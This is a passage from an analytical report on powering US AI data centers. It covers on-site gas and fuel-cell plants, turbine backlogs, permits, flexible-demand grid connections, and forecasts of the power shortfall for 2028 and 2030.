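| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | – | Weeks | 49–57% |
| Solar with batteries | Any | Higher than gas | Short | 1–2 years | No fuel |

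The waits for turbines have since grown. By September 2026 the earliest open production slots were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and buyers were paying extra for other customers' places in line. One slot sold for 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included. Engines are easier to get because utilities rarely want them. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives waits of one to three years for engines and two to four for large turbines.

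Fuel cells cause little air pollution and need few of the scarce skilled workers that a large gas plant needs, but the largest fuel-cell plants operating at the end of 2025 had capacities of only tens of megawatts. Fuel cells also respond slowly to sudden changes in demand, so they need banks of supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it almost instantly. A planned 2.45 GW plant in New Mexico might need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing supercapacitor installation is 58 MW.

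### Spare units and usable power

The US grid is available 99.93% of the time on average, which leaves about six hours a year without power. A data center with its own plant has no other plants to fall back on, so it needs spare generators to match this. Vendors recommend enough to cover one unexpected failure while another unit is out for maintenance. Pandey and colleagues work through two ways of supplying a 200 MW data center:

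- **Engines:** The developer installs 26 engines of 11 MW each, for a total of 286 MW. In normal operation 23 of them run at about 80% of full power, and three are spare.
- **Aeroderivative turbines:** The developer installs nine turbines of 30 MW each, for a total of 270 MW. Seven run at about 95% of full power, an eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth covers maintenance.

Nameplate capacity is 43% above the data center's demand in the first case and 35% above it in the second. Large turbines increase this excess, because one spare 400 MW unit adds 40% to the capacity of a 1 GW plant. The added capacity offsets part of their fuel advantage, unless the developer uses batteries, smaller generators or a grid connection as backup.

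At a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, more than 500 engines with a combined capacity of 2.3 GW will supply 1.4 GW of IT power for OpenAI. Most of the extra capacity covers cooling and electrical losses, which raise the campus's peak demand to about 2 GW. Spare engines account for the remaining 10 to 17%.

Some customers now accept more interruptions, which reduces the need for spare equipment. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators and aim for 99% availability, which allows up to 88 hours a year without power. This approach suits AI training because large runs already stop whenever chips fail.

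### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in four months in 2024. It rented truck-mounted 16 MW turbines and added 34 mobile gas engines, so it had to wait neither for a factory slot nor for the utility. Epoch AI notes that xAI began running turbines before it had permits for them. The on-site plant was a bridge, meaning that it supplied the data center until the utility could, after which the generators could become backup.

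Thousands of chips at xAI's data center started and stopped work together, making power demand jump by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. These swings wear out turbine shafts, so xAI installed Tesla batteries to absorb them, starting with 150 MW.

xAI started the larger Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025, when it bought a warehouse in Memphis. By August 22 the site had about 200 MW of cooling equipment. SemiAnalysis estimates that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to reach the same stage. The power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site in July 2025. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit, on the grounds that they were temporary. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW.

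Other developers may not be able to copy this. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court, and in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that federal emission standards apply to turbines of this size.

Even with all 41 turbines running, the permanent plant would cover only about 70% of the roughly 1.74 GW of facility power that Colossus 2 needed by late November. The rest has to come from the grid or other generators. The 1.9 GW of large turbines that xAI has ordered from the Korean company Doosan could eventually fill the gap.

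### Stargate in Abilene

Crusoe, which builds the Abilene campus for Oracle and OpenAI, supplements grid power with on-site generation. It installed ten turbines with a total nameplate capacity of 360 MW, five of them aeroderivatives from GE Vernova and five industrial turbines from a Caterpillar subsidiary. Crusoe also filed for its own 16-inch gas pipeline to a power plant at the site. Pipeline approval is simpler in Texas than in most states because one state commission handles it.

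The campus had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, which the turbines could have supplied alone. They could provide at most 31% of the 1.15 GW that the campus had by November, so the grid presumably supplies most of the rest. As the grid connection grows, the turbines can serve as backup power in place of diesel generators, which Crusoe did not include.

The turbines at Abilene therefore mainly saved time. A forecast that counts both the 360 MW of on-site supply and the full grid connection would count part of the data center twice.

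### Turbine production and backlogs

Three companies make about 85% of the world's gas turbines. One of them, GE Vernova, reported that its backlog of orders and reserved production slots grew from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the backlog reached 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and 116 GW in the second, when the company was taking reservations for 2031.

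| Maker | Planned production | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW a year in 2026, 24 GW by 2028 | 116 GW in June 2026, with reservations |
| Siemens Energy | 22 GW a year through 2027, over 30 GW by 2028–2030 | About 60 GW of orders in March 2026 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 30% increase, or double in two years | – |

GE Vernova would need almost five years to clear its backlog at the production rate it plans for 2028. Siemens Energy expected its orders and reservations to total 90 to 100 GW by the end of September 2026, according to S&P Global. Epoch AI cites Mitsubishi's plan to double production but could not convert it to gigawatts, while Pandey and colleagues found that the company had told investors of only a 30% increase.

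Turbine makers are cautious about expanding because demand has collapsed twice before. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, but less than 10 GW a year between 2017 and 2022. The turbine makers also depend on four Western suppliers for blades, which those suppliers make for the aircraft industry too. Engine makers are expanding faster. INNIO, which makes the engines at Shackelford, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

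Epoch AI calculates that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone could produce more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. Much less than this will power US AI:

1. US customers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's. If 20 to 40% of the turbines go to the US, that is 40 to 80 GW.
2. Planners accredit about 80% of a gas plant's capacity, which leaves 32 to 64 GW.
3. Utilities, factories and other buyers want turbines too. If data centers get half, they have 16 to 32 GW.

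The figure of one half is a guess. Siemens Energy attributed 65% of its most recent orders to AI at the end of 2025, whereas GE Vernova said AI made up a small part of its backlog. The US share may also be rising, since tED magazine reported that US demand was the main source of Siemens Energy's record orders in mid-2026. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* finds that the US and Canada account for just over a quarter of the value of the GE Vernova projects the firm tracks. A large turbine that ships in 2029 will probably not produce power until 2031, which lowers the total further.

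### Air permits and local opposition

A gas plant needs an air permit, and the rules get much stricter as the plant gets bigger. Regulators calculate how much pollution the plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. Small turbines and engines face a full federal review if they could emit 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. The review requires air-quality modeling, usually a year of monitoring data, and public comment. Even with good pollution controls, a plant of about 259 MW reaches 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so almost any plant for a gigawatt data center would need the full review.

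The limit is lower where the air is already poor. It is 100 tons in Northern Virginia and 25 tons in Dallas and Houston. A plant with the same controls would reach those limits at about 104 MW and 26 MW, respectively. This makes large gas plants near many existing data centers slow and expensive to build, if not impossible.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how permitting can delay a data center that has funding and a customer. In November 2025 the developer applied to build two turbine plants, each with emissions capped just below the 250-ton limit. The state considered caps that close to the limit unenforceable, so the developer lowered them to 245 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the state agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. The state's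 supreme court suspended the new permit proceeding in August and refused to let it resume in September.

Cleaner equipment shortens the federal process but doesn't end local opposition. The city of Hilliard, Ohio, for example, appealed the air permit for a 73 MW fuel-cell plant at an Amazon data center. Delay is an effective tactic for opponents because speed is the main reason to build on site.

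### Gas pipelines

Even with a pipeline near the site, the developer needs a contract for guaranteed gas delivery and often a new branch line. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due to open on August 15, 2026, but by that date its builder had no approved route and had not laid any pipe. The builder now says the pipeline will open in February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and enough for the full 2.45 GW only in mid-2028.

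Gas contracts also help separate real projects from speculative ones. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generators, but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW. It may sign more contracts, but for now 750 MW is the better estimate of its power supply.

### Transformers and switchgear

On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection but not the shortage of electrical equipment. A plant needs transformers to change the voltage and switchgear to control and interrupt the current. The data center needs much of the same equipment inside the building, so both draw on the same limited supply.

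The wait for transformers that connect large generators is three to four years, up from a historical norm of about 18 months, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Foley & Lardner give one to three years for large power transformers in general. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* calls these transformers the tightest bottleneck in power equipment supply. Transformer prices have risen about 75% since 2019, according to RMI. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* finds that demand for grid equipment grew 35% to 274% from 2019 to 2025, depending on the type.

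Manufacturers' order books suggest the shortage will last. GE Vernova's backlog of electrical equipment rose 60% to $42.2 billion (Phillips, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, October 2026). In a June 2026 study, RAND warned that weak supply chains can hold back grid-connected plants, on-site plants and temporary off-grid power. Developers can save some time by ordering standard units early and assembling them in factories, but other buyers then wait longer for production slots.

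### Off-grid solar

Solar panels need no gas pipeline or air permit, and manufacturers can supply them quickly. Epoch AI describes a proposal from late 2024 to build data centers of 100 MW to 1 GW in the Southwest with their own solar farms, batteries and a little gas backup. Its backers estimate that the region has room for more than 1,000 GW and that a large site would take about two years.

Running a data center on solar power takes a lot of land and equipment. Suppose a 1 GW data center runs around the clock in a place that gets the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day.

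- It uses 24 GWh a day, so it needs at least 4.8 GW of panels.
- At 30 square kilometers per gigawatt, the panels cover 144 square kilometers, well over twice the area of Manhattan.
- Batteries have to supply the other 19 hours, which takes about 19 GWh of storage before losses.

The panels and batteries would cost about $8.6 billion, assuming $1,000 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries. Holbrook and colleagues' figure for gas works out to about $3.6 billion per gigawatt of facility power, not including fuel. An AI company could afford the difference. The site would need more panels or more gas to get through cloudy weeks, and without spinning generators it would need extra equipment to keep its voltage stable and detect short circuits.

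Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used electric-car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. A gigawatt site would need about 400 times as many panels, so off-grid solar is unlikely to supply much of AI's power by 2028.

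### The forecast of 40 GW by 2028

In June 2026, Ontiveros and colleagues asked whether the US was heading toward more than 40 GW of behind-the-meter data centers by 2028. They expect on-site plants to power well over half of the data center capacity added from 2028 on. They reason that the grid's spare capacity will run out by 2027 and that the grid gains only about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, which other customers also need.

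The forecast requires extremely fast growth. The 3 GW of IT power expected at the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 4 GW of facility power. That would reach 17 GW at the end of 2028 if it doubled every year, or 38 GW if it tripled. On-site plants would have to power about half of the data center capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the US to add in 2027 and 2028.

The orders are large enough to make this possible. At Shackelford's ratio of spare engines, the 75 GW of generators on order could supply 64 to 68 GW of facility power. Customers ordered about 20 GW of that total in the second quarter of 2026, and the total excludes projects that have only been announced. But many of the generators will arrive after 2028, and some orders will fail. Developers are already reselling turbines from canceled projects. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest too, although its detailed tracking of orders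 is better evidence than a list of press releases.

On-site plants could plausibly supply 15 to 30 GW of facility power by the end of 2028. The low end assumes that capacity roughly doubles each year. The high end assumes that it grows faster, but that limits on permits, pipelines and transformers keep it from tripling each year. By the end of 2030, on-site plants could supply perhaps 40 to 65 GW if developers complete between three-fifths and nearly all of the plants they have ordered. RAND's figure of 49 GW of net behind-the-meter supply falls within the 2030 range. New orders for engines and fuel cells could raise the 2030 total, since both can still arrive in time.

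## Data centers that reduce demand at peak hours

A data center can connect to the grid without a new power plant if it uses less power during the few hours when supply is short. Duke University researchers estimated in 2025 that the existing US grid had room for 76 GW of this flexible demand if the new customers cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%. AI companies could easily make that cut, but many of the rules that would let flexible data centers connect sooner are unfinished, and FERC rejected the most ambitious plan in October 2026.

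### How the Duke study finds room on the grid

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) studied 22 balancing authorities, areas where one operator keeps electricity supply and demand equal. Together, these areas account for 95% of US demand.

1. The researchers took each area's hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and found its highest summer and winter peaks. They assumed that the grid could supply that much power again.
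2. They added a new customer that draws the same amount of power in every hour.
3. Whenever total demand rose above the past peak for that season, they cut the new customer's use by the excess.
4. They made the new customer larger until the cuts reached a chosen percentage of the energy it would use in a year at full power.

| Energy cut per year | Room for new demand | Equivalent hours of full shutdown | Hours with some cut | Average cut in those hours |
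|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 | 85 | 26% |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 | 177 | 25% |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 | 366 | 24% |

The 76 GW is a tenth of the record US peak demand. Raising flexible demand from 76 to 126 GW, a two-thirds increase, requires the new customers to cut 6.6 times as much energy use, because their demand exceeds the grid's spare capacity in more hours.

PJM has the most room for flexible customers, at 18 GW if they cut their use by 0.5%, followed by MISO with 15 GW and Texas with 10 GW, according to S&P Global. PJM can have this room despite the 6.8 GW shortfall in its July auction because the shortfall concerns the hours when the grid is most strained, and flexible customers would use little or no power then. They would neither worsen the shortfall nor fix it.

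### Partial cuts for a 1 GW site

A 0.25% cut in a data center's annual electricity use equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but a complete shutdown is rarely necessary because demand is only a little too high in most of the affected hours. Suppose ten flexible data centers of 1 GW each connect to a grid with a past peak of 100 GW and share any cuts equally.

| Demand from other customers | Room below the past peak | Total cut | Power left for each site |
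|---|---|---|---|
| 90 GW or less | 10 GW or more | None | 1,000 MW |
| 93 GW | 7 GW | 3 GW | 700 MW |
| 96 GW | 4 GW | 6 GW | 400 MW |
| 100 GW | None | 10 GW | None |

Each 1,000 MW site would use 8,760 GWh a year at full power, so a 0.25% cut would be 21.9 GWh. Spread over 85 hours, that is an average cut of about 260 MW, which leaves the site with 740 MW. Norris and colleagues found that the new customers would keep at least half their power in almost 90% of the affected hours.

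Pandey and colleagues estimate yearly revenue at $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, losing 0.25% of the site's output would cost $25 to $30 million per gigawatt a year, far less than waiting another year for full service would.

### What the study leaves out

The study treats each balancing authority as if power could flow freely within it, but a data center in Northern Virginia can't use spare capacity in Illinois if the lines between them are full. Some of the 76 GW is in places where developers don't want to build, or where a new site would still have to wait for a substation. Camus Energy, encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab later modeled individual sites in PJM, including their transmission limits, and found that data centers with flexible connections and their own capacity could open three to five years sooner. That supports the idea that flexibility can speed up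 connection at well-chosen sites, but it doesn't confirm the national total of 76 GW.

The study also uses past peaks, while demand from other customers is growing. If those customers in the example reached a peak of 103 GW and nobody built new plants, the grid would be 3 GW short even with all ten data centers switched off, because a data center can free up only the power it uses. Spare capacity would also shrink in all other hours, so data centers would have to reduce their demand for longer. The 76 GW estimate therefore depends on utilities adding enough supply for everyone else.

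Some of the capacity that appears spare in spring and fall is out of service for maintenance. In PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026), a PJM operations director warns that the nearly constant demand of data centers makes those seasons harder to manage. The Duke method compares demand with a past peak, when most plants were running, so it can overstate the spare capacity in those months.

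Long cold spells are a bigger problem. The average cut in the 0.25% case lasts less than two hours, but a winter shortage can last for days. In the earlier three-day example, a 1 GW data center that covered the whole shortage would give up 54 GWh, about two and a half times its yearly allowance under the 0.25% limit. The study's percentages are averages over several years, so a developer has to plan for a year much worse than the average.

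Many data centers reacting at once can also disturb the grid. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that on July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in PJM unexpectedly switched to their own generators after a routine transmission disturbance. It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, more than twice the size of the Northern Virginia incident in 2024. The switch was dangerous because it was sudden and unexpected. An operator that schedules cuts in advance can spread them over time and have other plants ready. In November, PJM asked FERC to approve rules that would keep large computing sites connected during such disturbances.

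### Pausing training, moving inference and starting generators

A data center has three main ways to reduce its use of grid power, and they have different costs.

- **Pausing or slowing training.** The developer saves the state of the model and continues later. If a 100-day run stopped for all 22 hours of a year's cuts, it would finish less than a day late. Idle chips still draw some power, so a pause does not bring demand to zero unless the operator also switches off the servers.
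- **Moving inference.** The company sends users' requests to a data center in another region. Users may notice nothing, but the other site needs idle chips and spare power of its own. A heat wave that covers both regions makes this less useful.
- **Starting backup generators.** The chips keep working, so the company loses no compute. But generators need fuel, their air permits often limit how long they can run, and many of Meta's sites have none. RAND's estimate of 11 to 106 GW from supplemental generation shows how uncertain this source is.

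The best-known field trial took place in Phoenix in May 2025. Emerald AI, which makes software that controls data center power, cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. Users had labeled each job by how much it could be delayed, and the software slowed or paused the flexible ones while keeping performance within the agreed limits.

The trial's 25% cut is almost exactly the average that the Duke study requires, and it lasted longer than the average event. But a frontier training run uses about a thousand times as many GPUs as the trial did, often all working on one job, so there may be no lower-priority work to slow down. The trial also did not test cutting a site's power by more than half, which would be necessary for a few hours a year.

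Google reduced the power it used for machine learning during three grid events in 2024 with the Omaha Public Power District, a Nebraska utility. In August 2025 it signed commercial agreements to make similar cuts for Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. These agreements show that a large AI company will accept limited cuts in return for power, but not that it could reduce demand across a whole gigawatt campus for days.

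### PJM's rejected curtailment plan

In July 2026, PJM's board approved a framework that would have let large data centers connect without bringing new power plants. In return, they would have had to cut their electricity use or switch to backup power when supplies ran low. PJM filed the plan with FERC on August 13.

PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) defined a large customer as one with a combined peak demand of at least 50 MW. The service would have covered new customers without enough capacity of their own, apart from any they were credited with from PJM's backstop procurement. PJM would have notified utilities as reserves tightened, then told them how much demand to cut in each area. States and utilities would have identified the affected customers.

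These cuts would have come at the first of three emergency levels, well before PJM cut off households. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) reports that they would also have come before cuts by customers PJM already pays to reduce demand. Data centers would therefore have lost power more often than NERC projects actual shortages to occur. PJM (2026) also planned to cap interruptible service for the region and each utility area, so not every data center could have counted on getting it.

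FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The decision leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Utilities can still negotiate flexible service with individual customers, but a common system across PJM now looks likely to take longer to arrange because the region covers so many states.

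A narrower option remains for data centers beside power plants. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create three new transmission services for them. One gives a data center temporary service until the utility finishes the grid upgrades needed for full service. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains that the customer agrees to have its power cut before the grid reaches an emergency and pays no capacity charge while on the temporary service. FERC set some of the terms in June 2026 and ordered further changes to PJM's rules, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026).

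### Texas law and federal orders

Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires customers of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025 to be able to cut their use or switch to backup generation when ERCOT orders it in an emergency. The law makes it safer for Texas to connect data centers before it has enough supply for them at every hour. But it does not give flexible sites priority in the queue, and the pause that Governor Abbott ordered in August 2026 covers all new data centers.

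Texas may also rely more on demand cuts than the Duke study supports. NERC counts 53 GW of demand reductions there in 2030, whereas the study finds room for only 10 GW of new flexible demand at a 0.5% cut. Both figures can be right because Texas is adding many power plants. Without those plants, data centers would face much longer cuts.

Federal rules are still in progress. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large customers. FERC responded in June 2026 with its six orders to the regional grid operators, which apply to customers above 50 MW on lines above 69 kilovolts, according to White & Case. Each operator had to show that its existing rules were fair or propose changes. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that the orders fell short of what the Trump administration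 wanted. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland (2026) in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

The operators filed their answers on November 16. Howland reports that PJM mainly proposed the joint one-year study of power plants and large customers, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. These filings do not yet give data centers a right to connect sooner. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, is further ahead because FERC has approved its interruptible service for large customers, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

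### Why data center companies objected to mandatory cuts

Before the August filing, PJM's market monitor had filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM could refuse large customers it couldn't serve reliably. The monitor wanted data centers to bring their own capacity or accept power cuts on request. Data center representatives, power plant owners and utilities objected that the monitor had not shown that PJM was failing to meet reliability standards, according to RTO Insider. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026.

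Companies have practical reasons to prefer voluntary agreements. A contract can limit the number and length of cuts, whereas an emergency rule may not limit either. Many data center owners are landlords, who can't pause their tenants' computing and may have promised them nearly continuous power. A rule that applied only to new data centers would also cut their power while a factory or an older data center next door kept running.

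These objections are strongest for a site that could get full service within a year or two anyway. For a developer facing a five-year wait, even several days of cuts a year would be worth accepting. Mandatory cuts also benefit the public. In a severe shortage somebody has to lose power, and PJM's plan would have protected households first, which voluntary contracts may not do.

### Flexible demand by 2028 and 2030

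Flexible connections could serve 15 to 38 GW of data centers by the end of 2030 if local grid limits, missing rules and developers' reluctance exclude half to four-fifths of the 76 GW. Perhaps only a third of that, or 5 to 13 GW, could connect by the end of 2028, because most of the rules are unsettled and sites still need lines and substations. These fractions are guesses, because nobody has yet run flexible connections on this scale.

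Part of the capacity gained from flexible data centers overlaps with the gains from grid batteries. Both rely on spare power outside peak hours, so a flexible data center running at full power overnight leaves less energy for recharging batteries. There is also overlap with on-site generators. A developer may count the same gas engines as its main power supply and as backup for a flexible connection, but each gigawatt the engines produce can support only one gigawatt of computing.

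## The estimates compared on one basis

Published forecasts imply that US data centers will need between 25 and 236 GW of additional power by 2030. With mid-range assumptions about demand and supply, the country would be about 16 GW short at the end of 2028 and 22 GW short at the end of 2030. Changing only the demand forecast can turn the 2030 shortfall into a surplus or more than double it.

### What new data centers would need

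The table below converts each forecast to the facility power that new US data centers would need at full load, counting those added between the end of 2025 and the end of the target year. The forecasts by Anthropic, EPRI (2025) and RAND cover only AI, so their figures are slightly low.

Several conversions rest on guesses. The table subtracts 15 GW from US AI totals for capacity already running at the end of 2025, which assumes that half of Epoch's world total was in the US. The 45 to 50% US share of the 327 GW in RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) is also a guess.

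For energy forecasts, the table assumes that data centers use 70% of their capacity on average, as in Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). Berkeley Lab's 50% refers to connection capacity, which includes redundancy that power plants don't have to supply. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large data centers Dominion serves in Virginia averaged 82% of their own peak in 2024. Using 82% instead of 70% would lower the energy-based results by about 15%.

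Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) projects that data centers' annual electricity use will grow by about 300 TWh by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that they will use 9 to 17% of US electricity, which Smith and colleagues put at roughly 390 to 800 TWh. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* counts about 85 GW of capacity requests. McKinsey's *Powering AI* projects 84 GW of new IT power, which it converts to 120 GW of total power.

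| Source | Made | Published figure | Conversion | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2028** | | | | |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | 50 GW, US AI | Minus 15 GW (guess) | 35 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | 464 TWh, all US | Minus 234 TWh in 2025, at 70% use (guess) | 38 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | 95 GW, all US, end of 2027 | Minus 45 GW | 50 GW by 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 68 GW added, all US | None | 68 GW |
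| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | 21 GW added in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, all US | Steady growth in between (guess) | 93 GW |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | About 94 GW added, all US | None | 94 GW |
| **By 2030** | | | | |
| EPRI | August 2025 | 50 GW, US AI | Minus 15 GW (guess) | 35 GW |
| Rabobank | May 2026 | 300 TWh added, all US | 70% use (guess) | 49 GW |
| EPRI | 2026 | 390–800 TWh, all US | Minus 234 TWh, at 70% use (guess) | 25–92 GW |
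| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | 649 TWh, all US | Minus 234 TWh, at 70% use (guess) | 68 GW |
| Sercy and Reed | 2025 | 103–197 GW added, all US customers | Minus reserves and 51 GW for other customers | 33–109 GW |
| Utilities, from Wilson and colleagues | November 2025 | 90 GW added, all US | None, or minus 25 GW for overstatement | 65–90 GW |
| S&P Global | – | 85 GW requested, all US | None | 85 GW |
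| McKinsey | 2026 | 84 GW of IT power added, all US | McKinsey's own | 120 GW |
| RAND | January 2025 | 327 GW, world AI | US share of 45–50% (guess), minus 15 GW (guess) | 132–149 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | As above | As above (guess) | 236 GW |

The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. In 2025, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used SemiAnalysis data showing that the US could bring a little over 80 GW of data centers online by 2030. SemiAnalysis now expects that much to come online in 2030 alone.

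The highest forecast, 236 GW, may be unaffordable. At Epoch AI's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $7 trillion. The credit rating agency Moody's expects the six largest buyers to spend around $785 billion this year and close to $1 trillion in 2027, according to Lichtenberg. Spending $1 trillion a year for five years would pay for 167 GW, some of it abroad. McKinsey's 120 GW would cost $3.6 trillion, or about $720 billion a year over five years, which these companies could afford.

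Connection requests to utilities are a weaker guide to power demand than chip sales or spending. McKinsey finds that these requests are nine times the demand it expects in 2030. Requests to American Electric Power's Ohio utility fell from 30 GW to 5.6 GW after it introduced a special tariff for large customers.

### Epoch AI's supply sum

In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that the US would quite likely have enough power for AI through 2030. It tested this against 100 GW of AI demand, above its own range of 30 to 80 GW, and listed three large sources of supply.

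| Source | Starting figure | After Epoch's discount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 100 GW | 80 GW | Older US forecasts, supported by turbine makers' worldwide production plans |
| Solar | 200 GW | 40 GW | Five more years of installation at the 2024 rate |
| Flexible demand | 76–126 GW | 76–126 GW | Room on the existing grid |

Epoch gives no total, but the discounted figures add up to 196 to 246 GW, about twice the demand. Little of this was committed. CSIS cites official data showing nearly 30 GW of gas plants due by 2030, and a broader S&P survey that found more than 70 GW. Planners would count 24 to 56 GW of that as dependable capacity, depending on the estimate. The solar figure assumes that a past trend continues, and almost none of the flexible demand was under contract.

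The sum also counts some capacity twice. Dividing solar capacity by five gives roughly its average output over the year, not its output when the grid is short of power. A data center supplied by solar farms therefore needs other plants at night, and flexible data centers would rely on spare output from those same plants. On-site gas turbines used as backup may also be counted under both gas and flexible demand.

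Epoch acknowledges that other buyers will take some of the gas turbines, but it doesn't subtract plant closures or growth in other customers' demand. RAND's figures imply 44 GW of closures, and the Department of Energy survey estimates that other customers' demand will grow by 51 GW. Subtracting both from 196 GW leaves 101 GW, about the 100 GW that AI would need, before any correction for double counting.

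Epoch's conclusion may still be right, because the sum leaves out gas engines, fuel cells and the grid's existing spare capacity. Developers have since placed 75 GW of firm orders for on-site equipment, which supports Epoch's argument that companies willing to buy the chips will also pay for power. But the margin is much smaller than a total of 196 GW would provide.

### Spare capacity and other customers

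Estimates of the grid's spare capacity range from almost nothing to 70 GW. CSIS finds effectively none nationally, Morgan Stanley estimates 15 GW and McKinsey 40 GW. S&P Global finds about 70 GW in the most constrained hours and expects the surplus to stay near that level. Its outlook already includes new plants, retirements and demand growth outside data centers, so adding new plants to the 70 GW would count them twice.

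Other customers will compete for new supply. Wilson and colleagues report that utilities expect these customers to add 70 GW to peak demand by 2030: 30 GW from manufacturing, 10 GW from oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW from everything else, including electric cars and heating. About 8 GW of the manufacturing growth is hydrogen production in Texas, which depends on uncertain federal policy.

Recent growth has been slower. Utility Dive's *Data center interconnection delays complicate demand forecasting* reports that NERC expected a summer peak of about 865 GW in 2026, only 23 GW more than in 2023. Data centers account for part of that increase. If demand from other customers grew by 5 GW a year, it would rise by 25 GW by 2030, half the Department of Energy's figure.

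### Three shortfall cases

The three cases vary data center demand, the share of grid projects that developers complete and the supply from on-site plants.

- **Data center demand:** The small case uses Smith and colleagues' forecasts. The middle case uses Morgan Stanley's June figure for 2028 and McKinsey's for 2030. The large case uses Morgan Stanley's October figure and half of RAND's world total, rounded to 150 GW after subtracting existing capacity.
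- **New grid supply:** RAND's net estimate is 33 GW by 2030 if developers complete about 15% of planned projects and 59 GW if they complete 20%. The middle case is halfway between. Three-fifths of each amount arrives by 2028.
- **On-site plants:** The cases use the low end, middle and high end of the earlier ranges of 15 to 30 GW by 2028 and 40 to 65 GW by 2030.

All three use Morgan Stanley's 15 GW of spare capacity, the middle of the earlier range for postponed closures, the low end for flexible connections, and about 50 GW of growth from other customers by 2030. The low figure for flexible connections allows for overlap with batteries and on-site generators. They include no separate deduction for reserves because PJM's accreditation of plants already allows for most outages. Regions that also need a margin of accredited capacity would have larger shortfalls.

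| GW added since the end of 2025 | Small, 2028 | Middle, 2028 | Large, 2028 | Small, 2030 | Middle, 2030 | Large, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wanted by data centers** | **38** | **68** | **94** | **68** | **120** | **150** |
| New grid supply, after retirements | 35 | 28 | 20 | 59 | 46 | 33 |
| Postponed closures | 12 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Spare grid capacity | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
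| Other customers' growth | −30 | −30 | −30 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| On-site plants | 30 | 22 | 15 | 65 | 52 | 40 |
| Flexible connections | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Available to data centers** | **67** | **52** | **37** | **124** | **98** | **73** |
| **Shortfall** | **4** | **16** | **57** | **7** | **22** | **77** |

In the small case, the country has more than enough power, but some data centers still wait for a power line or a substation. The table's figures for this case are based on a guess that these waits delay a tenth of new demand, though the result for 2028 is close to the 5 GW of capacity that Morgan Stanley expects to slip from 2028 to 2029.

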